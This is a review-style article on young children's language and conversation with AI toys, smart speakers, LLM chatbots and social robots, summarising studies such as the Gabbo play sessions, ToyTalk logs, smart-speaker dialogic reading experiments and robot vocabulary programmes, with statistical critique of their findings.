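In Britain, a poll by the British Standards Institution found that half of children owned an AI-enabled toy or device, according to The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026). The poll counted smart tablets, so it gives little idea of how many British children have a toy that talks, and its 50% can't be compared directly with the American 15%.

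Sales figures are even less reliable. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that an estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them designed for education. This is a news article, although it appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in June 2026, and its links lead to SNS Insider, a company that sells market reports.

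Global Info Research, another such company, estimates in *Global AI Interactive Toys Market 2026* (2026) that factories made 34.36 million AI toys in 2025, at an average price of about $80. Factories can make more toys than shops sell, but the gap of 12 million between the two estimates probably also reflects different definitions of an AI toy. Neither estimate shows how many of these toys can hold an open conversation, or how many children were still talking to theirs after a month.

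### What children ask

Logs avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on a parent's memory of what the child said. But they record the child's words as the machine recognised them, so a mumbled question may be missing or garbled.

For an early study of this kind, published in 2019, Lovato, Piper and Wartella recorded five- and six-year-olds talking to Google Assistant. The children often asked for facts about science, technology, maths and practical things such as the weather. They also asked many questions about the assistant itself, such as its age and favourite colour. The study predates assistants that run on LLMs, so it provides little evidence about how children use a machine that can keep a conversation going.

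Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) logged the questions that older children, aged eight to ten, asked an LLM chatbot over two weeks. Most of these questions were factual too, and only some were about the chatbot. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of the study, the children were curious about a wide range of topics, and their follow-up depended on how accurate they thought the answer was. Judging an answer before deciding what to ask next is closer to real conversation than asking a list of unrelated questions.

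How adults introduce a machine probably influences what children say to it. Harvard Learn Lab's *Science and Curiosity with AI* describes another two-week study, in which researchers introduce the child to "Curio the Catbot" on a video call. Parents learn that it is an app for answering questions, and the child then asks it about topics of interest several times a week. Logs from such a study will contain many questions, but they can't show whether the same child, left alone with Curio, would rather tell it a story.

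Personal questions seem to become less common as children get older or more used to the machine. Oranç and Ruggeri found that younger children and those with less experience of voice assistants asked more personal questions, while older and more experienced children were better at changing a question in response to the answer. The difference between the five-year-olds in 2019 and the eight-year-olds in 2025 fits this pattern. But both comparisons are between different children, and the second is also between different machines. Researchers would have to follow the same children for months to show that personal questions become less common.

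A child who asks a smart speaker its age may think it is alive, as adults tend to assume, but she may also be checking how it will respond or hoping for something funny. The distinction matters for the social-partner account of word learning, because a child who asks "Do you have a sister?" as a joke hasn't necessarily accepted the machine as a partner.

It would also help to know how long each exchange lasts, which a count of factual questions doesn't show. Suppose a girl asks why worms come out in the rain and hears three sentences about wet soil. If she then asks "But can they swim?" and the assistant answers, she is practising back-and-forth conversation, but if she walks off, she has heard a short lecture.

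### Three- to five-year-olds with Gabbo

Most preschoolers can't type, and they play with a toy as well as talking to it, so a log leaves out much of what happens. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge therefore filmed children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. Their project, published in March 2026, looked at what toys built on LLMs might mean for children up to age five. According to Sim, in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*, the children were three to five years old, and Gabbo contains a voice chatbot developed by OpenAI.

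Goodacre and Gibson surveyed people who work in early-years education, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. At children's centres in London, they filmed 14 children meeting Gabbo for the first time. After each session they interviewed the child and a parent, and had the child draw to help the conversation along. They focused on children from highly disadvantaged areas, and kept the study small to examine the play in detail.

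Besides talking through interruptions, Gabbo mixed up parents' and children's voices. Goodacre told Spichak that this made it hard for a parent and child to play with the toy together. Young children often talk with an adult's help. When a shy three-year-old says "Doggy", for example, her mother might add "Tell him what the doggy did", and a toy that takes the mother's words for the child's will reply to the wrong person.

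Pretend play also went badly. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. When another child told it that it was time to go to sleep, it said that it did not sleep. Both replies were contingent in the narrow sense that they were relevant to what the child had just said. But Gabbo's reply about the present gave the child nothing to add to, whereas a grandfather would probably have asked what was inside, and the child would have had to come up with a description.

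Some failures began with speech recognition. When a three-year-old told the toy, Gabbo, "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and suggested that they keep the fun going. A five-year-old who said "I love you" got a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided", which sounds like a safety rule that the model repeated aloud. Several children became visibly frustrated when the toy didn't seem to be listening. Others hugged and kissed it and said they loved it. Goodacre cautions that this affection may just reflect children's lively imaginations.

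In a secondhand summary for teachers, *In the News Teaching Activity*, Labram (2026) says that Gabbo rarely recognised mispronounced words and that some of its own language was too advanced for the children. Common Sense Media (2026) found similar faults when its staff tested AI toys, including unreliable voice recognition and replies that were often too complex for young children.

These faults would make recasts difficult. A toy must recognise "He falled in the puddle" before it can reply "He fell in the puddle?", and the children who most need the correction are often the hardest to understand. The reply must also be simple enough for the child to notice the change from "falled" to "fell".

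A study of 14 children can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if none of the 14 did something, nearly one in five children in the wider population could still do it. The children were also new to the toy. After a few weeks at home, a child might learn to wait until Gabbo finishes speaking, or might stop playing with it.

Despite what they saw, most parents and educators in the University of Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said "If it's sold, I want to buy it". Christ's College, Cambridge, where Gibson is a fellow, reports that the focus groups saw conversation with a toy as a possible way to support language. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a separate paper on early-years staff, reports that staff also saw a possible role for the toys in language but feared unknown effects, especially on privacy and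 child protection.

These hopes were mostly about what the toys might do one day. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance. Existing research also offered them little evidence about language. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found only seven relevant studies of toys for under-sixes, with little or nothing on how the toys affect development.

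### Older children put the toys to the test

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three plush toys, also made by Curio, over two sessions at the University of Washington. Afterwards, the children filled in comic panels to show what might happen if they kept playing (UW News, *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy*, 2026).

At first the children were curious. They asked the toys' names, tickled their toes but got no reaction, and were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven. The toys often responded poorly to harder questions. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil", and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

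A child who has stopped expecting sensible answers from a toy has less reason to listen or to phrase a question carefully, like toddlers who have learned that people on video don't respond. The setting may have encouraged the insults, though. The children were working in a group with researchers who design technology together with children, so finding fault was part of their task. The sessions took place in the summer of 2025, and newer toys may handle children's speech better.

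Xiao and colleagues gave children more control in a study published in October 2026. It involved 76 children aged seven to nine at a summer programme in five schools in the southeastern United States. Over two weeks, each child picked a familiar toy and used the ToyTalk system to decide on its job, personality and the rules it should follow. The children then typed or spoke to an AI version of the toy, which answered aloud.

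Nearly half of the 71 toys the researchers could identify were stuffed animals. The rest included cars, dolls, a guitar and a tennis ball. About 41% of the children gave their toy a helping job, such as tidying up, protecting people or assisting with homework and reading. Another 23% wanted it to keep people company or cheer them up, and the same share wanted it for games and adventures. Two-thirds described their toy as warm or happy, with words such as "kind" and "cute", and few emphasized that it was clever.

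The logs contain 2,539 messages from 68 of the children. The researchers classed 1,541 of these as tests, in which the child tried to learn something about the toy or check what it would do.

| What the child was testing | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who the toy was | 33% | "What's your favorite food?" |
| What it knew | 32% | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| What it could or would do | 21% | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
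| What it remembered | 9% | "What's my name?" |
| How it felt about the child | 4% | "Do you want to be best friends?" |

A third of the tests were about the toy's identity, although these children were about the same age as those who mostly asked the chatbot for facts in Oh, Zhang and Xu's study. This is a good reason to doubt that children simply outgrow personal questions. A child who has just decided that her guitar comforts sad people will naturally want to hear what it says about itself. In the lessons, teachers also asked the children to test their toys and used the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* as a source of questions, so the high share of tests doesn't show what children would do at home.

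Some children used fairly sophisticated language to test the toy. One child asked for a story, then a spooky story, then a funny one, changing one word at a time to see what happened. At least 19 children said something false to see whether the toy would go along with it. One of them claimed that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday, and repeated the claim after the toy correctly said Tuesday.

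Children also built on what the toy said. One had a toy shark that worked at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the shark mentioned its boss, Mr Krabs, the child ordered a burger, asked where Mr Krabs was, and then asked whether the shark was off work yet. The shark was worse at this, and answered the burger order with a joke about a patty that went to the doctor.

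The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which the toy clearly did not behave as the child expected. In 36 of them, it forgot or contradicted something already settled, often its own name. Children nearly always tried to fix the problem by talking. In 48 of the episodes they corrected the toy, reminded it or rephrased what they had said, and in 30 they insisted or repeated themselves. One child whose toy refused to cheer them up told it "listen yes you can". Children went back and changed the toy's settings only three times, although they could always do so.

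The children got practice in explaining themselves. An adult usually remembers the conversation and helps the child along, but here a seven-year-old had to keep track of the facts for the toy. The child told it "Your name is Will" and then asked its name to see whether the correction had worked. This may be useful exercise for a child who already speaks well, but a three-year-old who is still learning to tell a story needs a partner who can remember it for her.

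The model behind ToyTalk was also small compared with those in commercial chatbots, and a better one would probably forget less. In the second week, the researchers had the system include deliberate factual errors in some replies, such as the wrong number of apples the caterpillar ate, for a lesson on checking AI answers.

The 68 children sent an average of about 37 messages each over the whole workshop. In *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, Brushe and colleagues report that Australian four-year-olds had a median of 704 turns with adults in a 16-hour day, or about 37 turns every 50 minutes. At this rate, two weeks with the toy added fewer turns than an hour of ordinary family conversation. However, a typed message isn't the same as a spoken turn, and children with an AI toy at home could talk to it far more than the school timetable allowed.

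## Experiments with AI as a reading partner

It takes an experiment to show whether a machine improves a child's language, because in surveys and films of children at play, families have decided for themselves who uses one. In the best controlled experiments, a machine reads a story to a child and stops to ask questions about it. This technique, called dialogic reading, has good results when adults do it. It suits machines unusually well because the story fixes the topic, so the child's answers are easier to predict. A four-year-old will probably say "the shell", "a plate" or nothing when a smart speaker asks what the bears broke, but she could say anything when it asks about her day.

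### Three bears and a smart speaker

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, ran the founding experiment with 90 children aged three to six. They programmed a Google Home Mini, a smart speaker, to read aloud David Soman's picture book *Three Bears in a Boat* while the child followed along in a printed copy. The researchers used a recorded woman's voice because they wanted to test the conversation, not the quality of a synthetic voice.

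The device stopped nine times to ask a question. Six of the questions, such as "What did the bears break?", had answers in the text. The other three, such as "How did the bears search for the seashell?", required the child to infer or summarise something. Software transcribed the child's response and classified it as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or other, which included silence. The device then gave a reply that the researchers had written for that category.

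*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) gives an example of this feedback. After a child said why the bears had stopped at an island, the device judged the answer and then explained that the bears hoped to find a blue seashell there, because "the old salty bear" had told them to look on an island "shaped like a lumpy hat". The reply was contingent on the child's answer, but the device then went back to the story, however interesting that answer was.

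Even nine questions about one book took a lot of preparation. Twenty children tested the system over three rounds so that the researchers could add answers they had not foreseen. When asked what would happen with the weather, for example, many children said that it was scary instead of stormy, so the researchers added "scary" to the answers the software recognised. By the end, the way the software sorted answers closely matched the way a person would (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

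Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 33 children to the smart speaker and 31 to a trained experimenter who asked the same questions and gave the same scripted feedback. Another 26 children heard an experimenter read the story without questions. Right after the story, every child took a ten-item test with new questions. On most items, children earned two points for recalling the answer unaided, or one if they needed to pick it from three options. The maximum score was 22, and a child who remembered nothing could expect to get two or three points by guessing.

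The 2022 paper adds a fourth group of 27 children, who heard the smart speaker read the story without questions. It also scores the test slightly differently, with a maximum of 23.

| Who read the story | Questions | Children | Average score, 2021 paper (out of 22) | Average score, 2022 paper (out of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | 31 | 11.86 | 11.2 |
| Smart speaker | Yes | 33 | 11.73 | 11.6 |
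| Adult | No | 26 | 9.62 | 9.88 |
| Smart speaker | No | 27 | – | 8.67 |

In both papers, children who answered questions did better on the test. The gain in the first paper was about two points, equivalent to recalling one more answer unaided. Xu and colleagues estimated in 2022 that dialogic reading raised comprehension by 0.51 SD, after adjusting for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants. They found no clear sign that the gain depended on whether the adult or the smart speaker asked the questions.

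The children in the fourth group, who only listened to the smart speaker, had the lowest average of all, which rules out the novelty of a talking device as the explanation. A family that uses a smart speaker to play audiobooks probably won't see the benefits that these papers report.

### Probably one sample, not two

The two papers probably cover 117 children in total, not 207, because some of the same children seem to appear in both. Three of the four groups in the 2022 paper are the same sizes as the three groups in the 2021 paper, and their average scores on the vocabulary test before the story match (70.6, 66.7 and 68.8 in the 2021 paper; 70.58, 66.71 and 68.77 in the 2022 paper). Both studies recruited at five childcare centres and used the same book and nine questions. The 2022 paper does not cite the earlier one.

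The average ages differ by half a month in the smart speaker group and by three months in the group that listened to an adult who asked no questions, where the spread of vocabulary scores also differs. The average ages agree in the group that answered an adult's questions. Mistakes in a table could explain these differences more easily than chance could explain three matching group sizes and three matching averages.

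If both papers report on the same children, the 2022 paper is not an independent replication of the 2021 result. Its new evidence comes from the 27 children who heard the smart speaker without questions and from a closer analysis of how all the children behaved.

The overlap would also mean that small changes in scoring determined which partner children scored higher with. Children scored 0.13 points higher with the adult in the first paper and 0.4 points higher with the smart speaker in the second, and both differences are too small to mean much. The second paper gives more partial credit for putting pictures in order, and counts the places the bears visited only if the child retells them in order.

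### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The first paper's title describes the "same benefits" from a machine and a person. This claim is based on finding no statistically significant difference between the two, which is weaker than evidence that they are equal because a small study can miss a difference that matters.

The raw scores understate the gap between the partners because children in the smart speaker group started with slightly larger vocabularies and were about a month older. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the smart speaker group scored 0.20 SD lower than the group that read with an adult, or about one point on the test. The p-value was .29, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance 29% of the time if the partners were equally effective.

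We can use these two numbers to work out which true gaps are plausible. A p-value of .29 corresponds to an estimate about 1.06 standard errors from zero. The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with other children.

standard error = 0.20 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.19

95% interval = −0.20 ± (1.96 × 0.19) ≈ −0.57 to +0.17

The smart speaker could therefore be anywhere from 0.57 SD (three test points) worse than the adult to 0.17 SD (about one point) better.

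An adult's questions raised scores by 0.64 SD compared with plain reading. The interval for the gap between the adult and the machine is wide enough that the machine could provide only a small part of that benefit, or could do better than the adult. The study gives reasonable evidence that the machine's questions are better than none (a gain of 0.44 SD, p = .03), but it doesn't show whether they provide all of the adult's benefit or half of it.

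The 2022 analysis puts the gap at 0.04 SD in the adult's favour. That is reassuring, but if the estimate comes from the same children, it isn't independent evidence. To show that the partners are practically equal, researchers would need a much larger study. With the same design, it would take about 250 children per partner to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good partners differ by less than 0.2 SD. The data behind the 2022 paper are public, as *Conversational agents for dialogic reading* (2021), so others can check how much the estimate depends on the method of analysis.

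### The adult followed the machine's script

The finding in these studies that AI did as well as an adult is less impressive because the adult had to behave like the AI. The experimenters asked the nine questions and gave the prewritten feedback. If a child brought up something else, the experimenter answered briefly or said "okay" and didn't develop the conversation.

Guides to dialogic reading recommend questions that connect the story to the child's own life, but the script had none. A father reading the same book might say, "We went on a boat last summer. Were you scared?" and his daughter might then tell him about the waves and the life jacket. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that having both partners follow a script makes the comparison fairer but less like ordinary reading.

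An experimenter stayed in the room and dealt with technical problems. Before the story, the child practised talking to the device by telling it their age and favourite colour. Without this help, a three-year-old alone with a smart speaker at home might not answer nine questions in a row.

It's also unclear how much the feedback contributed, because the children who were asked questions always got feedback too. One way to test the questions alone would be to have a machine ask a question, pause and then carry on whatever the child says. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* describes a test close to this one. Two experimenters, one at each site, used the same ten scripted prompts, such as "What looks different now?", in person, over a video call and in a recording that imitated a conversation. As the title indicates, preschoolers benefited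 about equally from all three.

As with the tie between the smart speaker and the adult, failing to find a difference here doesn't prove that there is none. But the result suggests that, for preschoolers, a well-timed question may provide much of the benefit even if nobody listens to the answer. If so, matching a scripted adult doesn't require much, and this kind of test is a poor measure of whether a machine can hold a conversation.

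The youngest child in the 2022 sample was 37 months old, so the study also provides little evidence about toddlers, for whom the social-partner account predicts the biggest disadvantage from machines.

### Shorter answers to the machine

Dialogic reading is meant to get children talking as well as help them follow the story. Children said more to the adult than to the smart speaker, even though both used the same script. On the six easier questions, their answers averaged 3.24 words with the adult and 3.10 with the smart speaker. On the three harder ones, the averages were 7.84 and 5.81. Over the whole story, that comes to about 43 words with the adult and 36 with the smart speaker.

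The children said fewer words to the AI than to the adult, and most of the difference was in the harder answers, where practice is probably most useful. A child can answer "What did the bears break?" with one word, but explaining how the bears searched for a new shell means choosing several verbs and putting events in order. The children also used a wider range of words with the adult on these questions. They were no more accurate with the adult, though, and answered about half of all the questions correctly with either partner.

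Xu and colleagues suggest that the adult encouraged children to say more, for example by looking at them while they were thinking. A smart speaker can't look at a child, but it could say "Can you tell me more?", and the researchers recommend adding such prompts. However, children pronounced their answers slightly more clearly to the smart speaker than to the adult.

The difference between the adult and the smart speaker was larger when neither asked questions. In the 2022 paper, the researchers divided videos of the sessions into five-second segments and noted whether the child said anything about the story in each. Children listening to an adult talked about the story in 9% of the segments, compared with 3% for those listening to the speaker. In a 15-minute session, that is about 16 remarks or bursts of talk with the adult and 5 with the speaker. When the adult or speaker asked questions,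 the figures rose to 18% and 13%.

Xu and colleagues argue that questions improve comprehension partly by getting children to talk about the story. Children who talked more about the story understood it better, but the correlation was weak (0.23). Understanding could also lead to talk, since a child who has followed the plot has more to say about it. The researchers chose which kinds of talk to analyse partly based on which ones correlated with comprehension in this sample, and they warn that this makes the result more vulnerable to chance.

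Older children also say less to a machine. *How Children Learn with Artificial Intelligence* (Hurtado, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Michigan, compared 30 children who talked to a voice agent with 30 who talked to a person. The children, aged 7 to 13, listened to a recording of *Henry Huggins*, a chapter book for eight- or nine-year-olds, without pictures. Over 12 questions, the children who talked to the voice agent said an average of 85 words, and those who talked to a person said 110. The two groups' sentences were about equally complex.

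Hurtado also found a gap in accuracy during the story. Half the questions were about physical facts, such as the size of a dog, and half were about what characters thought or wanted, such as why Henry chose a particular moment to hang up the phone. After the story, a human examiner asked every child eight more questions.

| Questions | Correct with a person | Correct with the voice agent |
|---|---|---|
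| During the story, about characters' minds | 87.8% | 66.7% |
| During the story, about physical facts | 92.8% | 80.6% |
| After the story, about characters' minds | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| After the story, about physical facts | 98.3% | 92.7% |

During the story, children talking to the AI correctly answered an average of four out of six questions about characters' minds, while those talking to a person answered more than five. Hurtado concludes that AI is not yet as effective as a person at supporting comprehension. The gap largely disappeared when a person asked the questions afterwards, but nearly everyone got nearly everything right on that test, so it can't show whether both groups understood the story equally well.

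Another explanation is that the children understood more than they told the machine. Examiners often saw children hesitate to tell it they weren't sure, and had to prompt them to do so. Xu's smart speaker had a helpful reply to "I don't know", but could give it only if the child spoke up, whereas an adult would usually have noticed the child's puzzled face.

### Parents and trainee teachers

More recent experiments compare machines with adults who might actually read with children. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) is a trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. The researchers built an interactive e-book with a bilingual, LLM-based agent and randomly assigned each child to read with the agent or a parent. The agent asked questions and helped the child answer them, while the parents shared a book in the traditional way, without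 the agent's script.

Children who read with the agent did better on comprehension than the other group, but the two groups retold the story about equally well. The researchers tested the children immediately and after a delay, which is more informative than a single test straight after a story.

However, the comparison changed both the reading partner and the method, because the agent used a technique designed to improve comprehension. A parent who had learned to ask the same questions might have done as well or better. Some parents may also have struggled with English. The trial is therefore a good guide to what might happen if a similar family switched from its usual reading to this e-book, but it doesn't show that a machine is a better partner than a parent who uses the same technique.

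Children who read with a parent still showed more emotion and talked more about the story, even though an LLM, unlike Xu's script, can reply to an unexpected answer. Children who read with the agent looked at the book more and behaved more attentively.

For *Chatbot versus preservice teacher-led reading in primary schools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 127 pupils in mainland China to read a text with a chatbot, with a trainee teacher or alone. Reading with the chatbot improved overall comprehension about as much as reading with the trainee did. It led to higher scores on inferential questions, whose answers aren't stated in the text.

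A trainee teacher is harder to match than an experimenter with no teaching role, though presumably easier than an experienced teacher. The pupils who read alone are a less useful comparison, because the chatbot method included reading the text aloud as well as asking questions. A pupil who struggles to read the words on a page would benefit from hearing them, even without any conversation.

*AI vs. Parent*, a conference poster from April 2026, compares an LLM agent with parents in children's homes. Ten children aged 3.7 to 7.7 took part in 150 sessions over six weeks, some with the agent and some with a parent. Both gave structured literacy lessons and followed the lesson plan about equally well, so the parents were not simply reading as they normally would.

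Younger children learned more with their parents, while older ones did as well or better with the AI. Each child worked with both partners, so differences between children were less likely to distort the comparison than in a study with separate groups. But 15 sessions per child don't make up for having so few children. A couple of unusually shy three-year-olds could have produced the apparent effect of age. The result fits the idea that young children depend more on a familiar partner, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

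### Which children gain

Supporters of AI reading partners often hope to help children whose parents have little time to read to them or struggle to do so. Xu's experiments were a poor test of this because the children came from middle-class areas, and many had parents who studied or worked at a university. The median child scored higher on the vocabulary test than 83% of American children of the same age. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of questions depended on the size of a child's vocabulary, but few children in the sample had weak language skills.

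In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, nearly six years old on average, to a chatbot or a human partner, with or without dialogic reading. Both partners used the same reading technique, and the chatbot's support improved story comprehension about as much as the human's.

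The chatbot helped comprehension mainly in children whose language was already good. Their age and reading ability made no clear difference. We might expect this from a chatbot that depends on spoken answers. A child who can say "They looked under the rocks" gets a useful reply, but one who points at the picture or mumbles "there" may get a reply meant for silence, whereas a person can build on the pointing. Children at risk of language difficulties also gain less from dialogic reading with adults, so the chatbot's dependence on speech may not fully explain the result.

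In apparent contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that the chatbot particularly helped pupils who began with weaker reading skills and less motivation. Both results can be true because speaking and reading are different skills. A seven-year-old who talks fluently but reads slowly would benefit from hearing the text read aloud and discussing it, while a five-year-old with weak spoken language may not understand the question. The two research teams share four members, so it would be useful for other researchers to test the pattern.

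When a family chooses a reading app, the child's ability to hold a conversation may therefore matter more than the app's recommended age. Researchers could test this by recruiting enough children with weak spoken language and measuring how often the app interprets their speech correctly.

### Do children learn words?

The best-known results on AI reading partners concern story comprehension, and they don't show that these systems increase children's vocabulary. A child can follow a whole story without learning a new word from it. Xu and colleagues tested vocabulary only before the reading, to check that the groups were similar, so their study didn't measure whether children learned words from the story.

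The two results are similar in size but are for different outcomes. The gain of 0.59 SD from dialogic reading with parents was in the words children could say, whereas the 0.51 SD that Xu and colleagues found was in how well children remembered and understood a story they had heard a few minutes earlier.

Cheng and colleagues measured word learning and report that the chatbot improved it about as well as a human partner did. They report that the effect on comprehension depended on the child's language skills, but do not report this for word learning. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that an AI reading partner can teach words to children without a developmental disorder, but it comes from one sample of kindergarteners learning in Chinese.

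In *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading*, children gained about as much vocabulary with the AI agent as with their parents, including on the delayed test. The delayed result is encouraging for families learning a foreign language, because remembering a word later matters more than recognising it a minute after hearing it. But with about 33 children in each group, a difference would have to reach roughly half a standard deviation to be significant in a simple comparison, so the trial could have missed a considerable advantage for either partner. The trial also had no group without reading, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reading and how much from taking the test more than once or learning English elsewhere.

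Dong and colleagues tested a chatbot based on GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, with kindergarteners who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review by Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026), reports that children who read with the chatbot improved more in expressive vocabulary and in reading Chinese characters than those who read with a parent. The review lists no gain in story comprehension, whereas the agent's advantage in the 2025 trial was in comprehension and not in vocabulary.

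The chatbot may have suited these children in particular. It gave feedback in a neutral tone and adjusted its pace, which could help a child who gets distracted or upset by corrections. A tired parent may find it harder to stay patient when the child keeps wandering off. The result is therefore promising for children with ADHD, but it gives no reason to expect the same advantage for other children. Mitsea and colleagues also point out that families in trials like these know which treatment they are getting. This matters less for a vocabulary test than for a parent's rating of behaviour, but it could still affect how hard a family tries.

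The length of a programme may matter more for vocabulary than for comprehension. Xu and colleagues tested one session of about 15 minutes, whereas programmes in which adults improved children's general language through dialogic reading typically lasted four to eight weeks. In that time, a child can meet the same words in several books and start to use them. The researchers suggest testing an AI reading partner for a similar period in homes, schools or libraries. Such a trial would also show whether children are still willing to answer its questions after a month.

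## Robots and apps that teach words

To find out whether a machine can teach a child new words, researchers choose the words, have the machine use them, and test the child afterwards. Much of this work has used social robots, which can look at an object while naming it.

### From a robot's gaze to a robot's story

Eighteen-month-olds follow a robot's gaze but don't use it to work out what a new word means, but preschoolers do. In *Children Use Non-Verbal Cues to Learn New Words from Robots...* (2017), Kory Westlund, Dickens and colleagues showed 36 children pairs of unfamiliar animals. A person or a robot turned towards one animal and named it. When the two pictures were far apart, children later picked the right animal more often than chance, and did equally well with both partners. When the pictures were close together, it was hard to tell which one the partner was facing, and children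 learned from neither partner.

In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017) tested whether a robot's tone of voice matters. A furry robot called Tega told 45 children, about five years old on average, the story of the picture book *Frog, Where Are You?* and asked 11 questions during it. An actress recorded the robot's lines twice, once with lively intonation and once imitating a flat computer voice. An operator triggered each line, and the robot responded to children's answers with phrases that suit almost any answer, such as "Good thought".

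The researchers wrote two versions of the story, each with its own three target words. After each child had heard one version, they tested the child on all six words, which shows how many words children could identify without having heard them in the story. The children identified an average of 4.0 words by pointing to one of four pictures, but they could have learned at most three of them from the story.

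| Target words | Average correct, children who heard them (out of 3) | Average correct, children who did not (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| gopher, crag, lilypad | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| hollow, antlers, cliff | 2.21 | 1.62 |

Hearing the words in the story raised scores by about a third of a word on average. Nearly all of the gain was in the second set, but each version had just over 20 children, so that could easily be due to chance.

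The voice made no clear difference to how many words children recognised (3.8 with the lively voice and 4.2 with the flat one), but it may have affected how many they used. When the children retold the story to a puppet, 17 of them used at least one target word. Among these, those who had heard the lively voice used 1.6 target words on average, and those who had heard the flat one used 1.0.

Children who were still learning English identified 3.1 of the six words, compared with 4.5 for native speakers. Kory Westlund and colleagues didn't test the words beforehand, to avoid drawing attention to them, so this gap may only reflect which words the children already knew.

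### Ten weeks in preschool

A single story gives a child little chance to learn a word. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) describes a longer programme with 17 children aged four to six at two preschools in the Boston area. Over ten weeks, each child had eight sessions with a furry robot that a person operated remotely. The robot told stories about characters on a tablet and invited the child to tell some too. It used 24 target words, such as "plunge", "ancient" and "massive", in the first four sessions and again in new stories in the last four.

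On a test with four pictures per word, the average score rose from 13.4 to 18.9 out of 24. Guessing makes both scores too high, but it also makes the gain look smaller than it was. If a child knows *k* words and guesses the rest, the expected score is:

*k* + (24 − *k*) ÷ 4

By this formula, a score of 13.4 corresponds to about 10 known words and a score of 18.9 to about 17. The children may therefore have learned about seven words, although the average score rose by only 5.5 points.

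It's less clear that the children learned the words from the robot, because the study had no comparison group without a robot. Over ten weeks of preschool, a five-year-old could have learned "massive" from a teacher or a cartoon. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal also point out that the first test exposed the children to the words.

A comparison within the study gives better evidence that the stories themselves mattered. In its second half, the robot told most children stories matched to their language ability. A child with weaker language might hear that George the penguin "liked to climb up massive icebergs", while a more advanced child would hear a longer sentence about George climbing to the top and sliding down on his belly. A smaller group heard stories at the wrong level. Scores rose by 6.9 words in the matched group and 2.5 in the unmatched group, though the unmatched group began with only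 five children.

Many children also borrowed the robot's characters and phrases for their own stories. Those who borrowed more tended to score higher on the vocabulary test, but the link was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Does a robot teach more than a tablet?

Families and schools that already own tablets need to know whether a robot is worth the extra money. In the Netherlands, the European project L2TOR tested whether adding a robot to tablet lessons helps children learn English words (Vogt et al., *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, 2019). The study involved 194 children of about five. Over seven lessons, one group used only the tablet, a second used the tablet with a small humanoid robot, and a third used the tablet with a robot that also acted out the words with gestures. A control group danced with the robot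 but had no English lessons.

Children in every taught group learned some of the words. Those with the robot did about as well as those with only the tablet, and the gestures made no measurable difference. The researchers had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss a disappointing result or select a favorable one.

This is compatible with the experiment on unfamiliar animals, in which a child had to follow the robot's gaze to know which of two animals it was naming. A tablet can show the right picture, so the robot's gaze adds little information.

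Other comparisons have had mixed results. Antony and colleagues cite a study in which four- to six-year-olds learned about as much from a robot as from an adult or a tablet over two sessions, but strongly preferred the robot. They also cite a two-month programme in which preschoolers who used a robot improved more in word recognition and storytelling than those who used a tablet. If children keep returning to a robot they like, they could learn more from it over months even if it teaches no more per lesson, but seven lessons are too few to test this.

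### Mathematical words in a shared story

Scripted robots like these can't easily make up a story with a child. In *Mathemyths*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to build a storytelling agent that takes turns with a child to invent a story and works mathematical terms into it. In a study of 35 children aged four to eight, those who made up stories with the agent learned about as much mathematical language as those who did so with a person.

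As with the reading experiments, the finding of "similar" results is imprecise. With 17 or 18 children per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was nearly a full standard deviation. The study does show that an LLM can teach particular words in a story that nobody wrote beforehand, which scripted robots could not do.

### ELLA: four words in eight days

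Antony and colleagues placed the ELLA robot, which works without a hidden operator, in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. Each child's parents chose four words they thought the child didn't know. Four-year-old Grace (names are pseudonyms) got "imitate", "ordinary", "clumsy" and "massive". Natalie, who was five, got "apartment", "advocate", "justice" and "bait".

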